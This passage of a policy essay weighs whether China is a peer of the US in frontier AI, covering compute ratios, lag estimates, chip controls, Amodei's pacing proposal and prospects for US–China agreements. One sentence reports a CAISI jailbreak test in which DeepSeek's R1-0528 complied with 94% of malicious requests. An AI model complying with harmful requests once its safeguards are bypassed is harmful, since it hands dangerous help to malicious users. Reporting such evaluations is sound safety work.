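The most informative doubts about the third premise come from Chinese laboratories. At the January conference, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Lin added that Chinese companies already used most of their computing power to meet daily demand, according to eWeek.

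Lin's range is far above the national ratio, which gives the United States seven to nine times as many chips as China, but demand from users could explain some of the difference. If the United States has eight times as many chips and uses half of them for research and training, while China can spare only a fifth of its own, the American advantage in chips for that work is 20 to one.

Speakers at the conference put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. That forecast predates Kimi K3. It also doesn't directly address the third premise, because China could be a peer without overtaking the leaders, as long as the outcome remained in doubt.

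Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, citing how quickly Chinese firms had come to lead in electric cars. Yao also said that Chinese companies were good at improving existing methods but still lacked the appetite for risk needed to define the next one.

Leaders of Chinese AI labs have reasons to sound modest in public. They want Washington to allow chip sales and Beijing to provide money, and claiming to have caught up would weaken their case for both. Their specific complaints, such as Lin's about daily demand, deserve more weight than the odds they give of catching up.

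Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories stay close only through smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. The company thinks the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closed those routes. It cites a study estimating that the United States would then have about 11 times as much computing power as China.

That ratio alone wouldn't produce such a long lead. Under the assumptions that turned an eightfold advantage into an eight-month lag, an 11-fold advantage implies a lag of about nine months. If new methods also take six months to reach China, the lag rises to just over 12 months. A 24-month lag would need something more, such as AI research speeding up in the United States but not in China. The upper half of Anthropic's range therefore depends heavily on the argument about acceleration.

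Hassabis made a similar point in an interview, saying that Chinese companies had caught up quickly but produced few frontier innovations of their own, and that the two countries' models could diverge later as American infrastructure grew faster. Someone can therefore fully accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion.

### Acting on an uncertain answer

Whether China is a peer is a question of fact. Whether to treat it as one also depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *F* be the cost of treating China as a peer when it isn't, *M* the cost of failing to do so when it is, and *p* the probability that it is. Treating China as a peer then has the lower expected cost if

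$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If missing a real peer would be three times as harmful as a false alarm, a government should act as though China were a peer once it thinks the probability is above 25%. An official can do that sincerely while believing that China probably isn't one. So people who agree about how capable the models are can still disagree about policy, and someone who warns about China doesn't necessarily think it has caught up.

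Treating China as a peer when it is not one could start a needless race. Anthropic argues that close competition pushes companies to release models faster, with fewer precautions, and makes governments reluctant to impose rules. It also describes weaker safety practices in China, where only three of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a CAISI test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

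Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and cites a theoretical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which competing teams can skip precautions to go faster. In the model, adding teams increases the danger in some conditions and reduces it in others. The danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions.

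A lead over China also wouldn't remove the competitive pressure among American companies. If every Chinese laboratory were two years behind, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing for the same customers. The lead would give them room to slow down, but they would need an agreement or a law to make them do so.

Underestimating China is also risky. If Washington wrongly assumes that its lead is safe, it might sell chips that help China catch up, neglect defences against Chinese cyber attacks, or slow American laboratories without asking China to do the same. It might also put off talks with Beijing because it thinks Chinese models don't matter much, and then have less to offer when talks begin.

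The harms of these mistakes are hard to compare because each depends on how soon AI transforms the economy and warfare. Either mistake could be irreversible if that happens in two years, whereas 20 years would give both countries time to correct course.

### Chip controls

Controls work best against a rival that is close and still needs American inputs. They achieve little if the rival is too far behind to catch up, and they come too late once it can make its own chips. Supporters of controls therefore have to argue that China is both close and still dependent, as Anthropic does. The company wants Washington to act on smuggling, rented foreign data centres, chipmaking tools and distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has moved in this direction by advancing the MATCH Act, which would align American and allied controls on key chipmaking tools, according to Fudan University's account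 of the measures around the May summit in Beijing.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that selling China chips below Nvidia's best would stop Huawei from having the whole Chinese market to itself and using it to grow. That policy assumes the American lead is secure enough to survive the sales. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, warns in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that selling Nvidia's H200 could produce a divided world, in which American firms sell the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper models and put AI into machines and factories.

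Ding objects that controls slow China now but encourage it to build its own chip industry and arrange its supply chains so that future controls won't hurt it. The delay outweighs this long-term harm if AI decides the balance of power within two years, but if the effects take ten years or more, the controls may stop working just when they are needed. METR's findings strengthen the case for the shorter timetable, though faster progress in a laboratory doesn't guarantee faster change outside it.

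A smaller gap also raises questions that chip controls don't resolve. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) lists three: how tightly to guard access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," though he had just declared that China had caught up.

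### Slowing development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states and verify compliance. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice the American lead.

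How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on China's pace. Suppose American laboratories went from double speed back to the old pace. If China also moved at the old pace, it would not narrow the gap. If it moved 1.6 times as fast, as in the rough check above, it would gain 0.6 months of old-pace progress every month. A six-month lag at double speed equals 12 months of progress at the old pace, so the lead would last 20 months.

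That is about as much time as Amodei wants. The lead would last longer if Chinese laboratories depend on American models' answers, because they would have less to learn from if American laboratories slowed down. It would be shorter if Chinese laboratories have already found their own ways to speed up research. For a government that wanted to slow down, knowing how independent Chinese laboratories are would therefore matter more than knowing their latest benchmark scores.

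Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that in December Amodei supported a pause only if it was verifiable and included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubted such a pause would last and preferred a mix of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. Anthropic therefore treats China as a power whose consent matters for a pause, even though its position on chips is that China is a follower to be held back.

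Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Seeking cooperation while trying to widen the lead isn't contradictory, since governments often restrain a rival and negotiate with it at once, but it gives Beijing little reason to trust the offer.

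### Agreements with Beijing

Bessent said in May that talks with China on AI safety were possible because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). One aim of the talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Anthropic also thinks the prospects for talks are best when the United States has a large advantage.

One can also argue the opposite, because a follower has little reason to sign an agreement that freezes its disadvantage. Nuclear history supports both views. The United States was far ahead in warheads when it agreed with the Soviet Union to stop most nuclear tests in 1963. But the two countries did not limit their main weapons, long-range missiles, until 1972, after the Soviet Union had built about as many as the United States.

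An AI agreement would also need verification. Ding notes that one possible method is to monitor how owners use their chips through the chips themselves, and that tighter export controls would undermine such cooperation. China is less likely to accept monitoring through American chips if it can't buy them.

Chinese officials reject the idea of a race between two countries. In June, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026)). In August, the ministry objected to American pressure on other countries to choose sides (Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026)). When the US government considered sanctions over distillation, China's commerce ministry spoke of "AI hegemony" (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening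 sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

State media are more willing to discuss China's rank. China Daily's opinion article *Beyond the AI race* (2026) describes a growing view that China has gone from catching up to being one of the world's leading AI powers, then calls for cooperation. Beijing benefits if other governments consider it too important to leave out of any agreement, but loses if they see it as a threat to contain. Its statements therefore indicate how it wants to be treated, but are weak evidence of what its laboratories can do.

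The American government frames AI as a "race to achieve global dominance" in its AI Action Plan, as quoted by DW. But both governments have shown some interest in working together. After the May summit, China's foreign ministry said the two countries should jointly promote AI's development and governance, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that AI could help attackers find and exploit software flaws, and named Claude and GPT as examples.

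Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts still doubted President Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to slow AI development when they met that month. A narrower deal, such as one to keep dangerous models from criminals, doesn't require either side to concede who is ahead.

### One label or several

Kahl argues that AI is a set of separate competitions, over models, computing power, global standards and the use of AI in physical systems, and that each country may lead in some of them. Kahl calls the likely result an "asymmetric" form of AI bipolarity. On that view a single label for the whole rivalry hides more than it tells, and each decision needs its own:

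| Decision | What it depends on most | A sensible working assumption about China |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly to repair software flaws | When attackers will get a model of similar ability | A peer, since a few months is little time |
| Whether to restrict chips | Whether China can replace them in time | A close but dependent follower |
| Whether American laboratories can slow down | How fast China would advance without new American models | Uncertain, so test it before relying on a lead |
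| Whom to include in a safety agreement | Who could build a dangerous model | A peer, even if it is a year behind |
| How to compete for customers abroad | Price, openness and adequate quality | A peer in many markets |

The fourth row holds even if Tang is right that the gap is widening. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if a better model exists in the United States. For an agreement on such dangers, China counts as a peer once its laboratories can build models with these capabilities.

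Using separate labels for China makes it easier to choose whichever one is convenient. An official could call the American lead secure when defending chip sales to China and dangerously small when opposing safety rules. Different decisions can justify different labels, but every label should be based on the same estimate of how far behind China is, how much it depends on American inputs and how fast it is progressing.
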